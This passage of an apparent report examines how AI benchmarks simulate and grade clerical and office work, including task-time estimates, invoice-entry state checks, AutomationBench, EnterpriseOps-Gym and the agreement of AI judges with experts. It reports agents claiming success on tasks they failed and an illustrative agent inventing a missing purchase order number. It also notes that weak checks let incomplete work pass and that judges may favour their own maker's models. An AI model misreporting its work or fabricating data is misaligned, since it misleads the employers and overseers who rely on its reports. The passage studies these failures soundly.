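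Mercor also has a financial interest in the result. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He describes its business as giving AI developers and other companies the data and evaluations they need. He also notes that the US has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has evaluated the models. Mercor benefits from a finding that evaluations are missing, because it sells them, and the choice of 29 benchmarks pushes the estimate in that direction. This makes the exact figure of 90 percent less trustworthy, but the basic finding that benchmarks are concentrated in a few fields is still credible, because Wang and colleagues found much the same with a larger set of benchmarks.

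### How much of the day does a task take?

To convert tasks into hours, Mercor needed to know how long workers spend on each task. O*NET records how often they do a task but not how long it takes. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) calculated shares of working time from frequency by assuming that every task within an occupation takes equally long. If a clerk makes seven ten-minute phone calls in a day and spends three hours on one reconciliation, that assumption would give the calls seven times as much of the day as the reconciliation, although they take less than half as long.

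Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, tried to estimate the missing durations. Mercor used their results, which they published in August 2026. For each task, they calculate:

time per day = times done per day × time taken each time

The researchers get the first part from O*NET's frequency ratings, which they convert to times per day. "Hourly or more" counts as seven, "several times daily" as two, and "daily" as one. Ratings for rarer tasks become fractions, based on the hours and weeks that people in the occupation work. They then average these numbers across all the workers surveyed.

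For the second part, they used an AI model, GPT-5.2, to pick which task in every pair within an occupation takes longer to do once. They discarded uncertain answers and those that found no difference, then combined the rest into a ranking from longest to shortest. They used a ranking because asking a model directly for durations had produced working weeks that were too long.

A ranking doesn't contain any hours, so the researchers required the tasks in each occupation to add up to seven hours a day, which leaves an hour of a standard working day for breaks and anything O*NET doesn't list. They then used a linear program, a method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a set of constraints, to choose durations that fitted both the ranking and the seven-hour total. If more than one set of durations fitted, the program picked the one with the largest difference between the longest and shortest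 task. In 64 percent of occupations, no set fitted the whole ranking, so the researchers dropped constraints, starting with the shortest tasks, until one did.

The method is easier to inspect than a model's direct guess at the hours, but the results are still rough. When the researchers looked for other solutions that met the same constraints, the most different one they found was 1.5 hours away on average across all of an occupation's tasks, and about 6 hours away in the worst case. They call the average small, but in a seven-hour day it seems large enough to matter to someone studying a particular job.

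They also checked the rankings with workers in five occupations, two of which involve office work. Ten secretaries and administrative assistants ranked their own tasks, and their combined order agreed with the estimated order on about 80 percent of pairs. For eleven customer service representatives, agreement was about 75 percent, just short of statistical significance. The estimated order matched the workers' combined order about as closely as a typical worker's own ranking did. The check covered only the order of the tasks, and nobody timed the workers.

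Weighting tasks by the time they take considerably changes the share of some clerical jobs that AI could speed up. The table shows this share for each job, based on exposure labels like those of Eloundou and colleagues. The first column counts core tasks double, as they did, and the second weights tasks by estimated time.

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
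| Data entry keyers | 77% | 94% |
| Word processors and typists | 94% | 94% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 88% | 90% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 80% | 68% |

Insurance clerks look less exposed when the researchers measure exposure by working time instead of by a weighted list of tasks, because updating a record or processing a claim is quick, while tasks that need judgement or conversation take longer. Eleven occupations drop out of the 25 most exposed under the time measure, and nine of them are clerical or customer service jobs. Some drop out only because other jobs overtake them. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, drop out even though their own exposure rises. Keyers look more exposed by time, because the tasks that AI can't speed up make up 23 percent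 of their weighted list but only 6 percent of their estimated day.

The distinction between core and supplemental tasks is a poor proxy for the time spent on them, explaining only 1.3 percent of the variation in estimated time shares.

Knowing what share of working time each task takes could also help benchmark designers choose what to test. A few well-chosen tasks might cover most of a clerk's day, even if they made up only a small part of the task list.

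## How do benchmarks simulate data entry and other clerical work?

Much clerical work consists of changing records that other people rely on, such as entering an invoice, moving a meeting or correcting a customer's address. This work often produces no finished document to mark, so benchmark designers build a simulated office, let an AI agent make changes in it, and then inspect the resulting records.

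### Building the office

A simulated office consists of imitations of everyday software, such as email, a calendar, spreadsheets and a customer database. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) uses 47 of them, made by Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. Each imitation stores records and responds to commands in the same format as the real product, including its error messages. The agent searches a catalogue of commands, sends one, and reads the result, all without seeing a screen.

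The designers then load the applications with records, most of them irrelevant and a few meant to mislead the agent. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a €120,000 deal with Meridian Corp as won and tell the right team its value in dollars. The customer database also has deals with Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates, 1.10 and 1.30, and the agent has to use the more recent one, 1.30, to get the right answer of $156,000. The rule about which team to notify is in an email that the agent has to find.

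*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) simulates a company with more than 2,500 linked records, which are untidy in ways that office data can be. Some are incomplete, some have conflicting timestamps, and long lists can be cut off with no sign that more entries follow.

When the agent stops, a program runs a state check, which compares the final contents of the applications with the correct contents. Some checks look for changes the agent should have made, and others for changes it shouldn't have. The steps the agent took usually don't affect the result. Every agent starts from an identical copy of the simulated office, so one agent's mistakes don't affect the next.

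### An invoice task from start to finish

Accounts work suits this kind of test. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) includes 207 tasks in ERPNext, a business-management system. Each task runs on isolated data and ends with a check of the system's records. The task below is invented and combines elements of several benchmarks.

The designer sets up an accounting system with a list of suppliers and last quarter's invoices, and adds a folder of twelve scanned invoices. Each scan has 20 fields to enter into the system, including the purchase order number and the payment status. A policy document has two rules: never enter the same invoice twice, and if an invoice has no purchase order number, put it on hold and send a note to the purchasing team. The designer tells the AI to enter this week's invoices according to the policy.

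Two of the twelve invoices are traps. Invoice 4471 from Harlow Print is already in the system because a copy arrived by email last week. Another, from a cleaning firm, has no purchase order number and should be put on hold. The correct result is eleven new invoices, with ten ready for payment and one on hold.

Now suppose a hasty agent enters all twelve, and fills the gap on the cleaning invoice with the purchase order number from last month's bill. The state check would find this:

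| Check on the final records | Correct | Hasty agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary invoices with all fields right | 10 | 10 |
| Copies of Harlow Print invoice 4471 | 1 | 2 |
| New invoices in total | 11 | 12 |
| Purchase order number on the cleaning invoice | Blank | Last month's number |
| Status of the cleaning invoice | On hold | Ready for payment |
| Notes to purchasing | 1 | 0 |
| Older invoices altered | 0 | 0 |

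The agent fails, although it accurately entered 218 of the 220 fields on the eleven correct invoices, or 99.1 percent. The company would still pay Harlow Print twice and pay a cleaning bill that nobody had approved.

Each line of the table can be a short database query. The one for the duplicate might be:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Harlow Print' AND invoice_number = '4471';`

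This query should return 1. But it would still return 1 if the agent had entered a second copy of the invoice with the number typed as "04471". A careful designer therefore also counts the new invoices, which would reveal the duplicate.

The missing number is harder to test fairly, because the right response to a gap depends on what other information the simulated office contains. If the scan had lacked a supplier code, the agent could have looked it up, but nobody has recorded a purchase order for the cleaning, so the agent has to stop. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has 507 tests modelled on confidential support and operations cases from real companies. Requests in these tests may leave out necessary information, and the right action can depend on a policy or someone's approval. A clerk would often ask a colleague, but AutomationBench doesn't allow questions, so either the simulated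 office has to contain the answer or the policy has to cover the gap.

### What a state check catches and misses

An agent made almost exactly the Harlow Print mistake in a test by Salesforce, which sells customer-record software. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a run in which the agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. It gave the customer a suitable reply and used the right commands in the right order. Only the check of the final records revealed the mistake, because they showed 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

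The benchmark has 555 tasks, and 402 of them include a check on what the agent tells the customer. The 16 systems passed that check but failed the task in 650 runs, about a tenth of their runs on those tasks. Anyone grading only the reply would have counted these runs as successes. The best system in the main December 2026 results, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 83.6 percent of all tasks, and the two weakest completed 64.3 percent.

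A state check can only find errors in the records it examines. *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a sample task in which an agent prepares a folder for an external audit. The agent has to write four documents, including financial records showing revenue of $47.2 million by quarter, share the folder with two auditors, mark two incidents as resolved and delete an old budget report. The five checks cover whether the incidents are resolved, the folder exists, it has exactly four files and the auditors can view it. As described, none of them covers the revenue figures or whether the budget report was deleted. An agent could apparently pass with blank financial records, much as a script could pass the record-uploading task in section 1 with the wrong rows.

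State checks seem to work well where the correct answer is a particular value in a particular field. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found 15.3 percent of the verdicts wrong. None of the wrong verdicts were among the 24 from WorkArena, which checks fields in business records. They didn't review any recorded passes, though, and wrong passes may be the bigger problem. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of grading programs for other kinds of work, reports 158 faults, of which 91 made the grading too lenient and 29 too strict.

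### From OfficeBench to simulated companies

The current benchmarks grew out of three from 2024. OfficeBench has 300 tasks that combine documents, spreadsheets, a calendar and email. WorkArena has agents fill in forms and look things up in lists in ServiceNow, a commercial system for handling requests inside large organisations. It is the closest of the three to data entry, because the result is a saved record with the right values in its fields. TheAgentCompany simulates a whole software company, with 175 tasks that agents do through a browser and a command line. Agents earn part of the marks at each checkpoint in a task.

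Agents did badly at first. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites best results of 47 percent on OfficeBench's multi-application tasks and 24 to 30 percent on TheAgentCompany, though these figures are now old.

These early simulated offices were also simpler than real ones. Tang and colleagues count fewer than ten types of file in OfficeBench and fewer than twenty in TheAgentCompany, and WorkArena has only seven database tables. They also say that an agent can solve many tasks in benchmarks like OfficeBench and TheAgentCompany using mainly a single file, and that neither benchmark tests whether it can trace a file's earlier versions. The 2026 benchmarks add far more records, outdated versions of them, and rules about what the agent may do.

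### AutomationBench: misleading records and policy rules

AutomationBench has 600 public tasks, and more than 600 private ones that Zapier uses for its leaderboard. They cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources (HR). One of the public examples is a small piece of data entry. The facilities team has emailed details of a fire drill, and the agent has to enter it as a task in the project-planning software, with the right date, section and tag, and then announce it in a chat channel. The inbox has six emails that look relevant, among 30 that don't:

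| Sent | Sender | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 January, 10:00 | Facilities | Already read |
| 28 January, 09:15 | Facilities | None: this is the right one |
| 28 January, 10:00 | Facilities | About a safety audit |
| 28 January, 11:00 | Maintenance | Wrong team |
| 29 January, 08:00 | Facilities | Marked as a draft |
| 29 January, 09:00 | Facilities | Marked as superseded |

A policy spreadsheet forbids acting on drafts or superseded emails, so the most recent message is not the right one. To pass the task, the agent must pass all eleven checks on the result, several of which verify that it hasn't created tasks from the wrong emails or posted in the wrong channel.

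One check requires the announcement to contain the exact text "Due: 2026-02-18". The instruction doesn't specify that format, so unless the email does, an agent that wrote "due 18 February" would fail even if it entered everything correctly. Exact matching makes grading repeatable, but it can reject work that a manager would accept.

In April 2026 the best score was 9.9 percent, by Claude Opus 4.7. By late November the best overall score on version 1.0.6 was 56.32 percent, at an average cost of $1.69 per task, and Zapier listed a second system at 54.34 percent for about half the price. The best scores in each domain in early December were:

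| Domain | Best model | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.0% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.0% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65.0% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59.0% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46.0% |
| HR | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.3% |

Results have changed the most in finance. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (July 2026) reported that finance was the hardest of the six domains, and that agents achieved on average about a third of the individual objectives in its tasks. Five months later, the best model completed nearly two thirds of finance tasks in full.

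The difficulty lies mostly in finding the right record and noticing the rule that applies to it, rather than in typing values into the right fields. Shepard and Salimans also wrote a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions and no distracting records. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 1.5 percent on the real benchmark, completed 97 percent of them. When the researchers gave models hints about which commands to use, but not the values to enter, even small models scored roughly 80 to 100 percent on the regular tasks. This fits O*NET's list for data entry keyers, where most core tasks involve checking.

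The typical failures in April were also careless mistakes. Models stopped after one or two searches, or searched the customer database for information that was in a spreadsheet. Given a list of twelve emails to process, they often handled some and then reported that they had finished. The model reported success in 72 percent of Opus 4.7's failures and 91 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. This is worse for an employer than an error message, because nobody knows to look for the problem.

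Zapier started from workflows that customers had complained about when using its own agents, had AI models turn them into tasks, and made the tasks harder if models solved them too easily. It made the private tasks harder still. The benchmark therefore overrepresents work that is difficult for agents, so a score of 56 percent doesn't mean that agents can do 56 percent of this kind of office work. The benchmark also provides little evidence of what proportion of ordinary requests contain a trap.

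### EnterpriseOps-Gym: a connected database

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at ServiceNow, tests whether an agent can change one part of a large database without damaging the rest. It has 1,150 tasks in customer service, HR, IT support and everyday office software, with 164 database tables. The tables refer to one another, so a support case, for example, points to a customer in another table. An average task involves about 25 tables and takes an expert nine steps.

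The agents made familiar clerical errors. One model was asked to create an HR topic under a particular category, but it didn't look up the existing categories and created a topic that belonged to none of them. Others entered identification numbers they hadn't checked, or changed a record's status without taking the follow-up step that the policy required.

Thirty of the tasks can't be completed properly, because a policy forbids them or something necessary is missing. The agent should refuse and leave the records unchanged. The best model did this 53.9 percent of the time, so in nearly half of these cases it would have made the same kind of mistake as the agent that made up a purchase order number. Thirty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the models tested date from around the end of 2025.

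The original best score was 37.4 percent, by Claude Opus 4.5. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5, using Opus 4.8 as a fallback, led Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* with 51.1 percent, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4 percent. The agents get exactly the commands they need for each task, so they don't have to search for them as they do in AutomationBench.

Malay and colleagues also gave some models a plan written by a human expert, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on customer service tasks from 16.7 to 55.7 percent. A good plan includes much of the solution, such as which policy applies and what to look up first, so part of the improvement is unsurprising. Still, as in Zapier's experiment with hints, models were much better at carrying out the steps than at working out what they should be.

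### Workspace-Bench, OmegaUse-OfficeVal and EvoCowork: finding and preparing files

Clerks also work with files, and the hard part is often finding the current version. Workspace-Bench has 388 tasks set in the simulated folders of five employees, including an operations manager and a logistics manager. The folders hold 20,476 files of 74 types, including old drafts and reports with names such as "reviewed" and "final". The instructions are deliberately incomplete, so the agent has to explore. The tasks range from filling in forms to writing weekly reports, and a task requires about five files on average.

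On Workspace-Bench in May 2026, the best combination of model and harness, GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent, met about 60 percent of the grading criteria, and the average across all combinations was 43.3 percent. Agents did worst at tracing which version of a file came from which and at combining different types of file. A quarter of the criteria concern basics such as the file's name, format and location, so an agent can earn marks for a correctly filed report with the wrong contents. People working with AI tools scored 80.7 percent, ahead of the agents on the leaderboard, but that figure doesn't show what either people or agents can do alone.

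*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, focuses on longer jobs that a manager might give to a junior assistant. The team collected 1,715 requests from office workers and kept 100, most of which end in a Word document, presentation or spreadsheet. People who did the tasks without AI took 2.32 hours on average. Each task also has a price, supplied by practitioners or estimated by experts, and the average is $6.86, or about $3 an hour. These prices were converted from Chinese yuan, so they can't be compared directly with GDPval's, which are based on US wages.

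The grading program gives marks for finished work and takes away marks for damage that somebody would have to repair. The best model scored 17.91 in July 2026, about two thirds of the human score of 27.79, but it cost less and worked faster. Zhou and colleagues removed short and simple requests, so the result doesn't apply to the five-minute jobs that fill much of a clerk's day.

EvoCowork is the newest of the three and places the most emphasis on whether a colleague could use the files afterwards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCOWORK*, point out that a spreadsheet can show the right total without the formula that should produce it. That total will not update when somebody changes a figure. The benchmark checks for required formulas, editable tables, and agreement between files, such as whether a report quotes the same total as the workbook behind it.

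It has 240 tasks, split equally among presentations, documents, spreadsheets and "cross-office" jobs that produce several related files. The best combination in October 2026, GLM 5.3 in the Claude Code harness, scored 42.25 overall and 30.62 on cross-office jobs, which require between five and six files on average. Liu and colleagues tested only GLM 5.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set, so stronger models may do better. They also let a system revise its own harness after feedback on single-file tasks. One method raised scores on new single-file tasks by 4.90 points, but changed the cross-office score by only 0.03.

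EvoCowork adapts some of its tasks from OfficeBench, AutomationBench and OmegaUse-OfficeVal, so low scores on all four benchmarks are not entirely independent evidence that agents struggle with office work.

### Fields and records

The headline scores of these benchmarks look alike but are calculated differently. AutomationBench and EnterpriseOps-Gym give credit only when every check on a task passes, while the three file-based benchmarks give partial credit. Data entry can likewise be scored by correct fields or by fully correct records, and the choice makes a large difference to the score.

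If each field is right with the same probability, and errors are independent of one another, then:

share of records without errors = (field accuracy)ⁿ, where n is the number of fields

| Field accuracy | Error-free records, 20 fields | Error-free records, 50 fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 99.95% | 99.0% | 97.5% |

In a batch of 1,000 invoices with 20 fields each, raising the accuracy per field from 99 to 99.9 percent reduces the number of faulty invoices from about 182 to 20.

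If a system reads 1,000 invoices of 20 fields each and gets 99 percent of the fields right, 200 fields are wrong. The share of invoices without errors can range from 80 percent, if every error falls on a different invoice, to 99 percent, if all the errors fall on the same ten. Independent errors would leave about 82 percent of invoices clean, which is close to the worst case. Errors are rarely independent, because a blurred scan may spoil many fields at once, and you can't tell from the field score alone where in that range a system lies.

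In the July results for EnterpriseOps-Gym, Claude Fable 5 passed 79 percent of the checks but completed only 51 percent of the tasks. Tasks have 5.3 checks on average. If every task had that number and failures were independent, the model would have completed about 29 percent. Its failures were evidently concentrated in certain tasks, although some of the difference between 29 and 51 percent could arise because the number of checks varies from task to task.

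AutomationBench has produced three very different top scores, each based on a different way of counting success. In late November, the best systems in Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* achieved 94 percent of the objectives, meaning the individual changes that the tasks required. The best score fell to 79.3 percent when objectives counted only if the agent had broken no rules. On Zapier's own leaderboard, where a task counts only if everything is right, the best score was 56.32 percent.

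Counting a record as correct only if every field is right can also be too harsh. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday personal errands, includes a task in which agents had to choose a restaurant from conflicting information and name the files that supported the choice. They picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed every check in only 220, mostly because they left out file names. Whether that matters depends on what the names are for. On an invoice, for example, a wrong bank account number sends the payment to the wrong person, while a typing error in the description may have no effect.

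A benchmark that reports accuracy by field should therefore also report the number of fields per record, the share of records with no errors, and the share with an error in a field that affects payment or another decision. It should also count records that should not exist. The second Harlow Print invoice, for example, could have all 20 fields filled in correctly, and the agent might even get credit for it under a field score.

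An employer would want to compare these figures with the error rate of experienced keyers working from the same documents. Workspace-Bench and OmegaUse-OfficeVal don't provide that rate, because their human results are partial-credit scores on longer jobs. JobBench's task for data entry keyers doesn't provide it either, because its designers chose how many errors to include. If a keyer gets one field in a thousand wrong, an agent with 99 percent field accuracy would make ten times as many errors and, on 20-field invoices, produce about nine times as many faulty records.

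## How is the work graded, and can the grades be trusted?

A program can check whether an invoice has the right supplier code, but not whether a report is clear enough for a manager to act on. Somebody has to judge work like that, either an expert or an AI model. Benchmarks for office work use four main grading methods, and each can miss something important:

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
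| --- | --- | --- |
| State check | A program compares the final records with the correct ones | Errors in records that nobody wrote a check for |
| Rubric | A person or an AI model marks the deliverable against a list of criteria | Problems that aren't on the list |
| Blind comparison | An expert chooses between the AI's deliverable and a professional's, without knowing which is which | Whether the better one is good enough to use |
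| Elo rating | A judge compares deliverables from two AI models, and a formula turns many such results into a rating | Whether either model's work is good enough to use |

### Comparison with a professional's work

GDPval's main results come from blind comparisons. An expert in the occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks unlabelled deliverables from AI models and a professional. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the AI's deliverable. Counting ties as wins can raise it a lot. A model that wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 45 has a win rate of 40 percent, or 55 percent if ties count as wins.

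Experts can consider things that nobody thought to put on a list, such as a tone that would annoy a customer. But choosing the better of two deliverables doesn't establish whether either is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review deliverables from OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. These experts rated about 29 percent as bad or catastrophic, and in another 23 percent of cases they preferred the AI's version. The rest, almost half, were acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so an employer might happily use many deliverables that count as losses. A winning deliverable can also be useless, because both might contain a serious error.

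The comparisons were also not fully blind. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. An expert who recognised an AI's work might have graded it lower out of distrust or higher out of admiration, and the win rates don't show whether either happened.

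Presentation probably affects the result as well. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a long prompt about checking its files, mostly for formatting faults, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from catching errors in the content, since the prompt also encouraged it to check that its work was correct.

The biggest practical problem is how long grading takes. Each model produced three deliverables for each of the 220 public tasks, and three experts graded each deliverable, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work.

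### How often do graders agree?

To make grading cheaper, OpenAI trained an automated judge, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons with the help of a rubric. Patwardhan and colleagues then measured how often it agreed with the experts. They scored a loss for the AI as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and calculated:

agreement = 1 − |first grade − second grade|

Suppose three experts compare an AI's list of back orders with an order clerk's. Two call it a win for the AI and one calls it a tie. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. The two experts who chose a win agree fully (1), and each half agrees with the third (0.5), so the experts' average agreement is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 67 percent. If the automated judge scores the AI's list as a loss, its agreement with the three experts is 0,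 0 and 0.5, an average of 17 percent.

Across the benchmark, experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time and with the automated judge 65.7 percent of the time. The five-point gap matters more when compared with chance, because two graders who tossed coins and never called a tie would agree 50 percent of the time. Agreement between experts was 20.8 points above that level and agreement with the judge was 15.7 points above it, so the judge achieved about three quarters of the experts' improvement over chance. If the two graders instead chose at random among win, tie and loss, they would agree 56 percent of the time, and the judge's share would fall to about two thirds.

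Chance agreement is higher still when one side usually loses. Two graders who each picked the AI's deliverable at random one time in eight would agree 78 percent of the time without looking at the work. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that weak models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Either way, high agreement on weak models is little evidence that the grades for strong models are reliable.

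The win rate can still be informative when experts disagree. If they disagree because of differences in taste that favour neither side, the effect largely averages out over 1,980 comparisons, but a consistent bias remains however many comparisons there are.

The automated judge may have such a bias, because it agreed less with experts when grading the more capable models from OpenAI, which also made the judge. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with a 2024 finding by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that language models recognise and favour their own output. That explanation is plausible, but the agreement figures can't confirm it, because being too hard on OpenAI's models would lower agreement just as much as being too generous.

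The 65.7 percent figure also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the judge often couldn't grade or was likely to grade badly. Some needed the internet, for example, and others involved sounds it couldn't interpret. The researchers recommend using human experts and don't treat the judge as a full substitute for them.

### Elo ratings rank models

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. It uses only automated judges, and they compare one model's work with another's instead of with a professional's. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the process for version 2.1:

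1. Two models do the same task, and their submissions get the labels A and B at random.
2. An AI judge receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, with documents converted to text and images. It picks the better submission or calls a tie.
3. Early matches cover a wide range of opponents. Later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because those results are the most informative.
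4. A statistical model finds the ratings that best fit all the results, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

The ratings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

expected win rate of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857. Under the rating formula, a 9-point lead means Opus would win 51.3 percent of their matches. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so their order is uncertain.

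The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If Artificial Analysis added 500 points to every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same. A rating of 1866 therefore doesn't show whether the work is good enough to use. Suppose a task requires a list of back orders, and every model omits the orders that the warehouse has partly shipped. The judge still has to compare the lists, and the model with the clearest one will gain points, even though an order clerk couldn't rely on any of them.

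Artificial Analysis has to fix one point on the scale to give the ratings meaning. In June 2026, version 2 set human performance at 1000 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 2.1 instead sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Opus 5.5's rating now means that it should beat that model about 82 percent of the time, which helps only readers who already know how good the DeepSeek model's work is.

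The human reference point made scores easier to interpret, but readers had to trust the formula that converts them into win rates. According to systems-analysis.ru's wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1638 on the scale with the human reference point and 1890 on the older one. A score of 1638 implies that Opus 4.8 would beat professionals 97.5 percent of the time, but this is a prediction from matches that AI models judged. Even if experts confirmed it, that would show only that they preferred the model's work.

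There is better evidence that pairwise comparisons rank models correctly. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that these rankings strongly agree with rankings by accuracy where correct answers are available, which counts against the worry that comparisons mostly reward style. But GDPval's deliverables rarely have a single correct answer, so the finding supports GDPval-AA's ranking only indirectly.

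The choice of judge could still bias the ranking. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that the first version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. The current version uses a panel of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but only one of them judges each match. Over many matches, the panel dilutes any preference a judge has for its own maker's models. It doesn't correct a mistake in a particular match, because the other two judges don't assess that match.

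### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Graders agree more often when they answer narrower questions. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested this kind of grading on 24 investment-banking tasks, whose deliverables include spreadsheets and presentations. Two practising bankers separately judged whether each deliverable met each of its criteria, and they agreed on 92.1 percent of the 2,464 criteria.

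About two thirds of the criteria were met, so two graders who guessed "met" that often would agree 55.3 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the bankers, that gives (0.921 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553), or 0.82. The same calculation for GDPval's experts, with chance agreement at 50 percent, gives about 0.42. The two benchmarks involve different work, but the difference is large enough to suggest that graders agree much more easily on whether a figure matches its source than on which piece of work is better.

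Agreement on the criteria doesn't make them the right ones. JobBench's rubrics for data entry keyers, for example, don't cover the corrected master file. It is especially hard to list in advance everything a deliverable shouldn't contain. When the legal AI company Harvey asked experts to choose between two otherwise thorough pieces of legal work, invented content was one of the main reasons for their choice. Artificial Analysis therefore added a separate check to its version of Harvey's benchmark. One AI model lists statements that seem to contradict the source documents or have no basis in them, and a second pass tries to dismiss each objection. If a serious objection remains, the task scores zero, even if the deliverable meets every criterion in the rubric.

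Dücker and colleagues also compared four automated judges with the bankers' verdicts, after a senior reviewer had settled the disagreements. One of the four, Gandalf, is their own. It works as an agent, opening the files and deciding what to inspect for each criterion. The table shows how often the judges were wrong:

| What the judge had to check | Gandalf | Range of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
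| A value matches the source | 4.8% | 5.3–11.8% |
| Required sections and files are there | 4.9% | 7.0–13.6% |
| A calculated figure is right | 7.0% | 9.0–19.3% |
| Labels match the instructions | 9.0% | 9.7–16.0% |
| Values agree across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.1–28.8% |
| Layout and style | 16.1% | 16.2–25.0% |
| All criteria | 9.2% | 10.3–18.5% |

The judges did best on the checks that most resemble verifying data entry. They were much worse at tracing a value from one file to another, which is a large part of reconciling records.

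Opening the files helped only a little on the banking tasks. Archipelago, a judge that reads extracted text, was wrong 10.3 percent of the time, about a point more than Gandalf. On a second set of tasks, personal errands such as managing a calendar and sending messages, Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8 percent, while Gandalf's was 5.3 percent. A judge can't tell from a document whether the agent sent a message. This second set is closer to clerical work, where the result is often a changed record. But it has only 396 criteria and isn't public, and Gandalf's designers ran both comparisons.

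A banking task has about 100 criteria, so even Gandalf would get about nine of them wrong. Such errors matter more when a deliverable has to meet every criterion than when the score is the share of criteria met, because in a share, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Harvey's rubrics have a median of 55 criteria. If a judge wrongly failed 2 percent of the criteria that a deliverable met, and its errors were independent, a perfect deliverable would pass all 55 only about a third of the time (0.98⁵⁵ = 0.33, the same arithmetic as for fields and records in section 4).

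Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 AI models as judges on 2,458 verdicts about research reports and coding agents. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on criteria the work met and on criteria it didn't, so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50. The best scores were 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on coding, about the same as the human annotators' averages of 94.5 and 90.5.

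The result is encouraging, but the study has no office tasks, and the researchers removed about 6 percent of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Real rubrics would presumably include some criteria like these.

The judges made two main kinds of mistake. Some accepted work that met only part of a criterion, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding but lenient about research reports, so swapping one good judge for another could change every score on a leaderboard. Three of the leading judges made mostly different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16 percent on research and 21 percent on coding.

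In Peng and colleagues' voting experiment, asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict improved accuracy, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes can't fix a mistake the judge makes every time. Different models make different mistakes, so a panel of models voting on every criterion might fix more of them, but the experiment didn't test this.

Another option is to replace the judge with a program. For their benchmark of longer office jobs, Zhou and colleagues had AI agents turn expert-revised rubrics into checking code. They then compared the code's scores with experts' scores on each criterion and resolved the differences. The grading is repeatable, and the comparison should catch many bad checks. But experts can only check the code against deliverables they have seen, and a newer model may make mistakes that nobody anticipated.

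### A judge that worked until the models improved

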